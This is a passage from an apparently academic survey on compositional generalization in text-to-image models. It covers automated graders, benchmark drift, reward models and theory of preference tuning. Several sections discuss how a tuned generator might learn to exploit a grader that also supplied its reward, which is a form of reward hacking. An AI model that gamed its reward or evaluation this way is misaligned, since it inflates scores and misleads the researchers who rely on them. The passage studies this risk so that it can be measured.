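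The models that supply rewards during tuning are often the same kind as those that grade the test, and sometimes they are the same model. An error they share can then affect both tuning and testing. Suppose the prompt asks for a green bagel and a metal flamingo, and the scorer checks that the picture contains a bagel, a flamingo, something green and something metal, but not which object has which property. It would reward a metal bagel next to a green flamingo during tuning and count the same picture as correct during testing. The score would go up while the generator got no better at putting colors and materials on the right objects.

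### From detectors to questions

GenEval's grader uses an object detector trained on COCO photographs to find and outline the objects. To check colors, it masks the background around each object and uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. To check positions, it compares the coordinates of the boxes around the two objects, with a small buffer and a limit on how much the boxes may overlap.

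Kamath and colleagues point out that the masking works poorly on objects with holes, which distorts the color estimate. The overlap limit may reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the table's box probably covers much of the suitcase. Still, when GenEval came out, its verdicts matched human judgment on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where all the annotators agreed.

A detector can only check objects that it has a class for. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, replaced it with questions. The language model GPT-3 splits the prompt into elements and writes two questions about each. For "a photo of three dogs", the element "three" produces "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the numbers 1 to 4 as choices for the second. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the procedure drops any question on which the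 two models disagree. Finally, a visual question answering (VQA) model, which takes a picture and a question and returns an answer, works through the rest. If the right answers are $a_i$ and the VQA model's answers are $\hat a_i$, the picture's score is the share of matches:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

Hu and colleagues report that their metric has a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the metric and the raters put the images in the same order. CLIPScore, which compares CLIP's representations of the whole image and the whole prompt, reached 0.33.

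VQAScore uses one question: "Does this image show {prompt}? Answer in one word, Yes or No." The score is the probability that the VQA model assigns to "Yes". This reflects the model's uncertainty, which TIFA's right-or-wrong scoring discards, but it doesn't show which part of the image is wrong.

Soft-TIFA, the grader that Kamath and colleagues built for GenEval 2, takes something from both. It asks one question per atom, using templates that match the prompt templates, so no atom is left out. It then takes the probability $p_i$ that the VQA model gives to the correct answer and averages these in one of two ways:

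$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates how many atoms are right, and the geometric mean (GM) is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is right. "A green bagel to the left of a flamingo" has four atoms. Suppose the picture shows a green bagel and a flamingo, but the bagel is on the right. The VQA model might give 0.95 to each of the three correct atoms and 0.10 to the position:

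$$\text{AM} = \frac{3(0.95) + 0.10}{4} \approx 0.74 \qquad \text{GM} = (0.95^3 \times 0.10)^{1/4} \approx 0.54$$

The geometric mean penalizes the mistake more than the arithmetic mean does, but a person judging the whole picture would give it zero. The penalty also weakens as prompts get longer, so the same mistake lowers the score much less in a 10-atom prompt than in a 4-atom one, which matters when comparing gains across atomicities. With nine atoms at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.87 and the geometric mean is 0.76.

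Scores also depend on which mean a paper reports. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) lists an arithmetic mean of 83.3 and a geometric mean of 42.1 for the untuned image generator FLUX.2-dev on GenEval 2.

Kamath and colleagues compared graders by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the VQA model, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. With GPT-4o, VQAScore did slightly better than Soft-TIFA, 91.2% to 90.6%, so using separate questions isn't always better. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a grader could do well on it and still score every picture much too high.

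Some atoms are harder to grade than others. For verbs such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA gave four recent generators an average of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0. Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-FineEval*, compared several graders with human ratings on T2I-CompBench. That benchmark's own grader uses a VQA model for attributes, a detector for spatial relations, CLIPScore for other relations and a mix for complex scenes. Their new grader, T2I-FineEval, also cuts the picture into boxes around single objects and pairs of objects, then asks about each box. These are the average rank correlations with human ratings:

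| Category | T2I-CompBench's grader | TIFA | T2I-FineEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Shape | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Spatial relations | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Other relations | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Complex scenes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The images came from older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the VQA models are old too, so the exact values are dated. But every grader in the table did better on color than on relations, and the detector beat both question-based graders on "to the left of". An automatic score for a color prompt, such as green bagels, therefore deserves more trust than one for a relation prompt, such as flamingos chasing bagels.

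### Benchmark drift

A fixed grader can also agree less and less with people as generators improve and their pictures change. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. In December 2025 they published an audit of GenEval with eight generators. They made one picture for each of the 553 prompts with each generator, then repeated this with rewritten prompts for the six generators whose training had included rewriting. Three people judged each picture and the majority decided, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

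| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
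| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's score is within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. With rewritten prompts, people scored the four newest generators between 94.8 and 96.7, which leaves very little room for improvement. GenEval's scores of 80 to 87 make that room look larger than it is.

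Drift can also reverse rankings. Without rewriting, Bagel scores 3.4 points higher than Gemini on GenEval but 5.4 points lower in human judgments. Kamath and colleagues note that papers usually report GenEval gains of 2 to 3 points, which are much smaller than these errors.

In one of their examples, Bagel drew a toothbrush in the right place, but the detector labeled it a bird. They suspect this is because toothbrushes in COCO tend to be in bathrooms and hands, while birds tend to be in the sky. The example is especially relevant here because the grader itself failed on a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting.

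Mun and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Their method, EPIC, checks each picture against a list of requirements, then edits the picture or generates a new one until every check passes or the budget runs out. It doesn't tune the generator. GenEval's grader rejected 227 of the resulting pictures, but the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those correct. The 190 included 32 of the 36 pictures rejected for position and all 16 rejected for missing one of two objects.

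The 84% is a share of the rejected pictures, the only ones audited, so it doesn't measure how often GenEval rejects correct pictures. The audit also relied on another AI model instead of people. If there were four pictures per prompt, as the category scores imply, counting the 190 as correct would raise EPIC's GenEval score from 90% to about 98%, assuming none of the accepted pictures were wrong.

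Replacing the detector with a VQA model solves the problem only temporarily. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three generations of Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each model, VQAScore matched human judgments well on image generators older than the model and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less. With the oldest Qwen model, its AUROC across all eight generators was 93.0%, compared with 87.0% for VQAScore. Soft-TIFA's narrow questions may be less sensitive to changes in how pictures look, although Kamath and colleagues warn that it could drift too, given more time.

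GenEval 2 leaves much more room for improvement. For half of its prompts, a person marked which atoms were right in each picture. Without prompt rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of atoms right but only 31.0% of whole prompts. Qwen-Image with rewriting had the best prompt-level result, 35.8%.

Arithmetic explains most of this gap. If every atom independently had an 84.4% chance of being right, about 36% of pictures would be completely right across prompts of 3 to 10 atoms. At 10 atoms, though, the same calculation predicts 18%, and people judged only 4% of pictures completely right. That 4% is rough because it represents about two pictures out of 50. One likely reason for the shortfall is that long prompts contain more of the difficult atoms. Gemini got 99% of objects and 91% of attributes right, but only about 70% of counts and positions.

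### How grader errors distort a gain

It's tempting to assume that grader errors cancel out when the same grader scores the base model and the tuned model. They cancel only in part. Let $s$ be the true share of correct pictures, $a$ the share of correct pictures that the grader accepts, and $b$ the share of incorrect pictures that it accepts by mistake. The measured score is then

$$m = a\,s + b\,(1-s)$$

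If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both models, the measured gain is $(a-b)$ times the true gain, so grading errors can shrink an improvement but can't create one. This may not hold if tuning changes $a$ or $b$. In this example, the base model's true score is 0.40, with $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.05$, so its measured score is 0.39.

| What happens to the grader's errors | $a$ after tuning | $b$ after tuning | True score after tuning | Measured score | Measured gain |
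|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.645 | 0.255 |
| It rejects more correct pictures | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| It accepts more incorrect pictures | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The last two rows have the same measured gain, but the model improved by 0.30 in one and not at all in the other. The second row could result from drift, if tuning gives pictures a look that the grader handles badly. We would expect the third if the tuned model has learned to exploit the grader, which is a particular risk when the grader also supplied the reward.

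A measured gain can also overstate the real improvement if the tuned model's correct pictures are easier for the detector to recognize. This may have happened in the Flow-GRPO experiments from Section 1, where a detector supplied the reward and GenEval's detector graded the result. Tuning raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. In the audit by Kamath and colleagues, GenEval never scored a generator above 0.872, even when people judged about 95% of its pictures correct.

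The tuned model is very unlikely to have reached 0.95 just by being right more often than Gemini. It probably also draws objects in a way that the detector recognizes more easily. If so, some of the gain comes from pictures that were already correct but that the detector used to reject. This effect is unlikely to explain most of the 32-point gain, because people scored the closely related Stable Diffusion 3 Medium only 5.4 points higher than GenEval did.

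$a$ and $b$ can differ between prompts with familiar combinations and prompts with new ones. A grader that associates toothbrushes with bathrooms will more often reject correct pictures of toothbrushes elsewhere. The measured gain on new combinations would then be too small, and a researcher might blame the generator for the grader's failure to generalize.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Learned reward models have to generalize too. The usual test gives the reward model two outputs for the same prompt and checks whether it gives the higher score to the one people preferred, which random scoring would do half the time.

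A reward model can be a separate network (explicit) or implicit in a model tuned with DPO. The implicit reward is the $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ from Section 1, so an output scores highly if tuning made it more likely. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds on text in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets at a time, then tested them on held-out data from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

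On the familiar data, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so neither was clearly better. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The explicit model was also more accurate when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the source of the answers changed.

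The explicit reward model also gave better results when used for tuning. Lin and colleagues started from a model tuned with DPO and ran two more rounds, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label new answers. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

This gap is strange because the two kinds of reward model can share the same data, loss and underlying language model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced it to how each computes its score. An explicit reward model applies a small output layer to the network's internal representation of the text, while the implicit reward adds up changes in the probability of each token. Theory and experiments indicated that this makes the implicit reward rely more on superficial,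 token-level cues. It can therefore give a good answer a poor score when the wording is unfamiliar.

These experiments changed the topic, the wording or the model that wrote the answers, but didn't test new combinations of familiar concepts. A scorer that relies on which words are present should have particular trouble with such combinations, since two prompts can use the same words and ask for different pictures.

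### Preference scorers and wrong compositions

The evidence for images is more direct, and it's not encouraging. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether popular preference scorers rate a caption that fits an image above one that doesn't. HPSv3, one of the larger scorers and generally the best of those tested, was right 66.9% of the time on Winoground, where the two captions use the same words in a different order, and 62.7% of the time on a counting test. On SugarCrepe, another caption-matching test, it did worse than older and smaller scorers, so more training comparisons and a larger network haven't reliably fixed the problem.

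*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) compared PickScore with GenEval 2's grader on 307,772 images from four strong generators. In pairs of images made from the same prompt, both scorers gave the same image the higher score between 52.5% and 56.7% of the time, depending on the generator, with 50% expected by chance. PickScore's ranking of two such images is therefore almost no help in telling which one has more of its atoms right, at least according to GenEval 2's grader.

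PickScore isn't necessarily wrong in these cases, because people also care about lighting and style, and two pictures can have the same atoms right. The composition scores also came from a VQA model, which makes mistakes too. Still, a reward that agrees with the composition grader on only 55 out of 100 pairs does little to train the generator to improve its composition.

Yu and Lu also argue that PickScore is saturated on strong generators. Its average was 0.887 to 0.907, and its standard deviation was less than 5% of its average, compared with about 18 to 23% for GenEval 2's grader. I find this less convincing than the low agreement. GRPO divides score differences by the standard deviation within each group, so it would scale even tiny differences up to the usual size. A narrow range would therefore do harm only if those differences were mostly noise.

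In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), tuning an image generator on a preference reward alone pushed it toward generic embellishment, and it sometimes left out things the prompt had asked for. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the prompt recovered more of the requested content.

The researchers then added a penalty for unwanted extras and audited 205 failures of the best resulting model. They repeatedly found garbled or unrequested text, and photorealistic images where the prompt had asked for another style. When they applied the penalty to every prompt, it removed harmless background details and left flat white backgrounds.

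Composition scores can also rise while preference scores fall. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, EPIC raised its generator's VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896, but scores from two preference scorers fell, from 11.01 to 10.61 on HPSv3 and from 1.21 to 1.04 on ImageReward. A researcher could report this result as an improvement or a setback, depending on which scorer they used.

### Grading with a different model

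The natural safeguard is to grade the test with a model that wasn't used for the reward. Yu and Lu didn't do this for their main composition results, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored every atom both during tuning and on GenEval 2. They kept the test prompts out of tuning and chose their settings on separate prompts, which prevents leakage but doesn't correct for errors the judge makes in both tuning and testing. If Qwen3-VL-8B can't count past five, its scores give the generator no training signal for telling six flamingos from seven, and the test won't detect the mistake. They also report scores on Qwen-Image-Bench, but that benchmark measures overall quality, so it can't confirm a gain in composition.

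Switching to another scoring formula isn't enough either, because Soft-TIFA and VQAScore use different questions but depend on the same processing of the picture if both run on Qwen3-VL. Suppose two graders each accept 10% of incorrect pictures. Only 1% of incorrect pictures would get past both if their errors were independent, but 10% still would if their errors were identical. Two graders that share a backbone (the pretrained network underneath) are probably closer to having identical errors. Models from different companies may also share some errors, because they train on similar data.

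However, sharing a model with the grader doesn't necessarily inflate a score. EPIC does most of its checking with specialized tools, such as a detector and a depth estimator. When Mun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B do all the checking instead, the GenEval 2 score fell from 71.5 to 63.7, even though the grader, Soft-TIFA, also relies on a Qwen3-VL model. The specialized tools were apparently better at finding mistakes, by enough to outweigh any advantage from matching the grader.

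Human judgments are the best check, and they can be less favorable than automated scores. Mun and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol break the DrawBench prompts into separate requirements, then had Qwen3-VL-32B grade the pictures against them. EPIC raised the geometric mean from 65.3 to 77.6. Volunteers also compared pairs of pictures without knowing which method had made each one. Counting ties as half, they preferred EPIC's picture for fit to the prompt 54.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50% after correction for multiple comparisons. Preference between two pictures is a less sensitive measure than a list of requirements, so there could still be a real improvement, but it was less obvious to people than the 12-point gain suggests.

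Nobody needs 23,226 annotations to check a grader. People can judge a random sample of accepted pictures and a random sample of rejected ones, separately for the base and tuned models and for familiar and new combinations. With 100 pictures in each sample, that's 800 judgments. The true score can then be estimated as

$$s = m \cdot P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) + (1-m) \cdot P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rejected})$$

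This would distinguish the two cases in the earlier example that both had a measured score of 0.54. If the model had really improved, people would find about 97% of the accepted pictures and 38% of the rejected ones correct. If it had only learned to fool the grader, they would find 67% of the accepted pictures and 9% of the rejected ones correct.

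## What theory and small synthetic models predict

An exact theory describes how preference fine-tuning changes a model's responses to the prompts used in tuning, but it doesn't extend to other prompts. A separate body of theory addresses new combinations of concepts, but nearly all of it concerns supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct outputs. Most experiments with small models trained on pictures of simple shapes also use supervised learning.

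### The best possible result on a tuning prompt

Section 1 gave the ideal result of the KL-penalized objective without deriving it. The derivation is short, and Rafailov and colleagues take it from earlier work. For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over the model's own outputs, of

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The result from Section 1 is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. When we put this into the objective, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ cancels and leaves

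$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best possible tuned model is $\pi^*$.

If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the base model succeeds with probability $p$, the ideal tuned model succeeds with probability $p^*$, where

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

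So tuning multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. A base model that draws the prompt correctly 5% of the time has odds of 1 to 19, which become 148 to 19, a success rate of about 89%. If it succeeds only 0.05% of the time, the odds go from 1 to 1,999 to 148 to 1,999, a success rate of about 7%.

Real training would probably do even worse on the rare case, because GRPO needs at least one success in a group. A group of 64 outputs contains a success 96% of the time at a base rate of 5%, but only 3% of the time at 0.05%. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues more generally that the probability a pretrained language model puts on good responses is both necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed.

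The reward also has to be higher for correct pictures than for swapped ones. The scorer from Section 3 gives the same score to a green bagel and a metal flamingo as to the version with the properties swapped. Suppose the base model draws the correct picture 5% of the time and the swapped one 15% of the time. With a reward of 1 for both, the ideal tuned model draws the correct picture 24% of the time and the swapped one 73% of the time. Correct pictures become more common only because failures with a lower reward, such as a missing flamingo, become rarer. The model still draws three swapped pictures for every correct one, whatever the value of $\beta$.

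Models often start with a low success rate on new combinations. In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) counted how often relations such as "dog chasing ball" occurred in the training captions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old image generator with public training data. They then had people rate how well generated images matched each relation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among relations whose reverse never occurred, a tenfold increase in frequency went with a rise of 0.31 in the rating. 18 of 26 prompts succeeded when the relation had occurred more than 100 times, but success was rare when it had never occurred. Newer generators do much better, but the same tuning could still produce very different gains on common and uncommon combinations.

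### Prompts outside the tuning set

As Section 1 noted, the objective has no term for prompts outside the tuning set, so their outputs could get better or worse without changing it. If the model were a lookup table with separate entries for every prompt, tuning would leave new prompts exactly as they were. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change made for the umbrella and the monkey also affects the bagel and the flamingo. Let $J_{\text{tune}}$ be the objective on the tuning prompts and $J_{\text{new}}$ the success rate on a new prompt, both as functions of the parameters $\theta$. After one small training step of size $\eta$,

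$$J_{\text{new}}(\theta + \eta \nabla J_{\text{tune}}) - J_{\text{new}}(\theta) \approx \eta\, \nabla J_{\text{tune}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{new}}$$

The product on the right is positive if the parameter changes that help on the tuning prompts also help on the new one. If tuning strengthens a general mechanism for putting one object to the left of another, it should also help on the bagel prompt. If it strengthens something specific to umbrellas and monkeys, the product could be close to zero, or negative if the change disrupts something the bagel prompt depends on. Both kinds of change can raise the reward on the tuning prompts equally, and the optimum doesn't determine which one occurs.

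### How errors multiply

A prompt with many atoms can remain difficult even if the model improves on every atom. If the model gets each of ten atoms right independently with probability 0.90, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. At 0.95 per atom, this rises to 60%, and reaching 90% requires about 0.99 per atom.

This affects what tuning can learn from long prompts. If each of ten atoms succeeds independently half the time, all ten are right in about 0.1% of pictures. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a reward only for fully correct pictures, the ideal tuned model gets 13% of pictures fully correct, but before tuning, a group of 64 pictures contains a fully correct one only 6% of the time. If the reward is instead the fraction of atoms that are right, nearly every group has better and worse pictures to learn from. But each correct atom adds only 0.1 to the reward, so at the optimum its success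 rate rises from 50% to just 62%, and 0.9% of pictures are fully correct. Partial credit is easier to learn from, but it needs a weaker KL penalty or a larger reward to have much effect.

Atoms often don't fail independently. If the flamingo is missing, the atoms for its material and position fail too, so one mistake accounts for three failed atoms. For example, suppose each of two objects appears 90% of the time, independently of the other. When the objects they depend on are present, the color, material and position are each right 95% of the time. The whole prompt then succeeds 69% of the time, but multiplying the separately measured success rates of the five atoms would predict only 46%.

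Interference has the opposite effect. Objects may compete for space or merge, so a model that draws a bagel well by itself may draw it badly next to a flamingo. Per-atom success then falls as prompts get longer, and a calculation based on short prompts overestimates success on longer ones. In chains of list operations, early mistakes also carry forward, which He and colleagues give as part of the reason for weak transfer from single skills to combined tasks.

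### When composition provably carries over

For supervised learning, researchers have proved that some models must handle new combinations correctly. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider outputs of the form

$$f(z_1,\dots,z_K) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Each $z_k$ describes one component, for example by giving an object's position, shape, size and color. The function $\varphi_k$ draws that component, and $C$ combines the drawings into one picture. The training data must meet two conditions. It must include every value of each component but need not include every combination, which Wiedemer and colleagues call compositional support. It must also contain enough information about each component. If one object always hides the left half of another, the model cannot learn what that half looks like.

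The model must also use the correct $C$ from the start, which is a demanding requirement. To test how much this matters, Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 pictures of two simple shapes. In the hard version, one shape stayed at or near a standard configuration while the other varied freely, so most pairs of configurations never occurred. The "compositional" network drew each shape separately and then overlaid the two, while the "monolithic" network drew everything at once. The scores are $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average picture.

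| Training pairs | Network | Pairs like those in training | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Monolithic | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One shape near standard | Monolithic | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One shape near standard | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| One shape near standard, some positions never shown | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The monolithic network did well after random training, so it could draw two shapes, but it failed badly on the withheld pairs. In the last row, the errors occurred exactly where positions were missing. A different compositional network did not meet the condition about revealing enough and still scored 0.979 on all pairs, so these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

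Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, don't assume that $C$ is known, but they limit the model's capacity. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer that fits its training data perfectly also generalizes to new combinations and longer sequences, provided that the training data covers every pair of tokens. If we treat the atoms of the bagel prompt as tokens, the guarantee applies only when every pair of them had already occurred in training, such as green with bagel, metal with flamingo, and green with metal.

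They also explain why unrestricted models have no such guarantee. A model with enough capacity can represent a function that equals the true one on the training combinations but is off by a constant everywhere else, so it fits the training data perfectly and is wrong on every new combination. This shows only that a bad solution exists, and Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge that ordinary training might never reach it.

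Other work relaxes the assumptions. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) notes that several earlier guarantees require each component to make a separate, additive contribution to the output, and it replaces this with a weaker condition for classification. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) allows components to interact but limits how complex the interactions can be. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, with a proof checked in the programming language Lean. The condition is that the structure of the model's computation matches the structure of the task, and that each component's internal representation holds enough information for the training data and nothing redundant. This seems very hard to check for a large image generator.

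In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how much training data models need to learn composition when the structure isn't built in. They trained small language models from scratch on a two-step task. One random rule turned the first two tokens into a hidden value, and another turned that value and the third token into the answer. If two opening pairs give the same answer whenever the same third token follows, a model can learn to treat them as interchangeable. It can then answer a new input by swapping in a familiar pair. Chang and colleagues define coverage as the set of inputs that such swaps can reach from the training data.

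Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. This was expected because the rules were random, so nothing in the training data could reveal a missing entry. Inside coverage, 5,000 training examples were enough to give every swap the test needed at least one supporting shared context, but the model needed around 20,000 to reach near-perfect accuracy. It also got inputs right sooner when they had more supporting contexts. Similarly, Lake and Baroni found that "jump" became easier to recombine after appearing in more commands.

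Chang and colleagues proved that the necessary data grows roughly as $n^{2.5 - 0.5/k}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of contexts required per swap. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary takes almost five times as much data. The exponent hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. When the second token affected the answer both directly and through the hidden value, the models failed to generalize fully even after training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. Training them to write out the hidden value helped but didn't solve the problem.

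A model can also score well on unseen sequences of operations without combining the operations, if those sequences have the same overall effect as ones it was trained on. For example, inserting 4 at the front of a list and then deleting the front item leaves the list unchanged, and so does inserting and deleting 4 at the end, so training on one could be enough to get the other right. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes counting a sequence as new only if its overall effect differs from that of every training sequence.

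### Diffusion models trained on simple shapes

Diffusion models, the image generators described in Section 1, can learn to compose without the built-in structure of the compositional network. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained one from scratch on 5,000 images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight possible combinations, a large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. The model received a code for each property instead of a sentence, so a text encoder couldn't be the cause of any failure.

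The model learned to draw the training combinations first. It learned combinations one change away from them at around the 20th pass through the data, and the small blue triangle, two changes away, appeared suddenly at around the 40th. Before then, shape and size were already fairly reliable but color wasn't, and one unreliable concept was enough to make the whole picture wrong.

Okawa and colleagues capture this in a toy formula. If the model has a chance $p$ of acquiring each of $n$ independent skills at every time step, and never forgets one, then after $t$ steps it has all of them with probability

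$$\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, a single skill is present 64% of the time after 20 steps, but three skills are all present only 26% of the time. After 60 steps, the figures are 95% and 87%. Someone who tests a model halfway through training could therefore conclude that it can't combine concepts when it only needs more training.

More training didn't fix every failure. In another version of the experiment, one property value occurred in training only with triangles, and the model then drew triangles when the code specified circles. Okawa and colleagues fine-tuned it on some of the missing combinations, but it either kept making the mistake or learned the new examples and lost earlier abilities. This shows that a few corrective examples may not separate two concepts that a model has learned as one. It doesn't show that reward tuning would fail in the same way, because the experiment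 used supervised fine-tuning, a tiny model and a deliberately misleading dataset.

In later experiments, composition depended on details of training. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of generator on similar shapes. Models that predicted continuous values composed well, while MaskGIT, which picks from a fixed set of image codes, did poorly on combinations two changes away from those in training. Most of MaskGIT's improvement came from changing its output from discrete codes to continuous values.

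Hiding each property's label 10% of the time during training usually broke composition in a continuous model too, even though every label was present when the model generated its test images. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports the same problem with label dropping, a common practice that allows guidance to be adjusted later. Without label dropping, a model trained on 10,000 shape images reached 99% accuracy on unseen combinations. Real captions often omit properties, such as the color of broccoli, which may be one reason large image generators compose less reliably than the best small ones.

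The most systematic of these experiments is in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026). It used grids like the one in Section 2, but with ten values on each side, and withheld 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 of the ten diagonals. One grid paired the color of a sphere with the color of a cube, another paired a color with a number of spheres, and a third paired a color with the direction from one sphere to another. The models had about 90 million parameters and trained from scratch on 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images. The number of images stayed nearly constant as diagonals were removed, so the models saw fewer combinations but more images of each.

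Accuracy on the withheld pairs fell as more diagonals were missing in all three grids. Larger datasets raised accuracy, but the decline occurred at every dataset size. It was smallest for colors and largest for directions. With half the grid withheld, color errors tended to be near misses, such as red or blue for purple, and counts were usually off by one. Direction errors had no clear pattern. Accuracy on familiar pairs stayed high for colors and directions, so the failures there came from combining familiar concepts. Counting was less accurate even on familiar pairs, which makes its failures harder to interpret. In a version with everyday objects such as dogs and laptops, the model often drew only one of the two objects in a withheld pair.

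This suggests spending a fixed budget for tuning prompts on many different combinations instead of many examples of a few. But Jeong and colleagues trained on correct images, and preference tuning could give different results.

### What a theory of tuning would have to add

The research above concerns pretraining or other supervised learning, except for the KL formula, *The Coverage Principle* and the work of He and colleagues on reinforcement learning. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but on captioned images and without a reward. The model became more accurate on spatial relations but worse at counting, even though the training loss fell for both. They tested it on the training prompts, so the result does not show whether the changes extend to new combinations.

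Tuning starts from a pretrained model, which may have already learned what "to the left of" means and only need to act on it more reliably. This could make new combinations much easier than they are for a model trained from scratch. But reward tuning depends on the model producing correct pictures itself, whereas supervised training supplies one for every prompt. If the base model never succeeds on a quarter of the tuning prompts, those prompts yield no correct pictures to reinforce, and the model effectively trains on a smaller variety of combinations than the prompt list contains.

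None of the work above provides a theory of tuning. Such a theory would have to predict the product $\nabla J_{\text{tune}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{new}}$ for prompts that share some atoms but not others, predict how it changes over thousands of steps, and allow for reward models that misjudge unfamiliar combinations.

Until there is such a theory, a simple baseline is to use the odds formula and assume that tuning multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on familiar and new combinations. Suppose success on familiar prompts rises from 50% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 4. A new combination that starts at 20% should then reach 50%. Both gain 30 points, but tuning removes 60% of the errors on the familiar prompts and 38% on the new combination. So removing a smaller share of errors on new combinations doesn't by itself show that tuning had a weaker effect there, especially when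 the base model did much worse on them to begin with.

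## Image models tested on withheld objects, counts and pairs

The first papers to tune text-to-image models with reinforcement learning appeared in 2023, and they usually included a test on prompts that the tuning hadn't used. These tests were small, and most measured how attractive the pictures were. Flow-GRPO, from 2025, is more useful here because its reward and tests both check whether the pictures show the right objects in the right places.

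### New animals, prettier pictures

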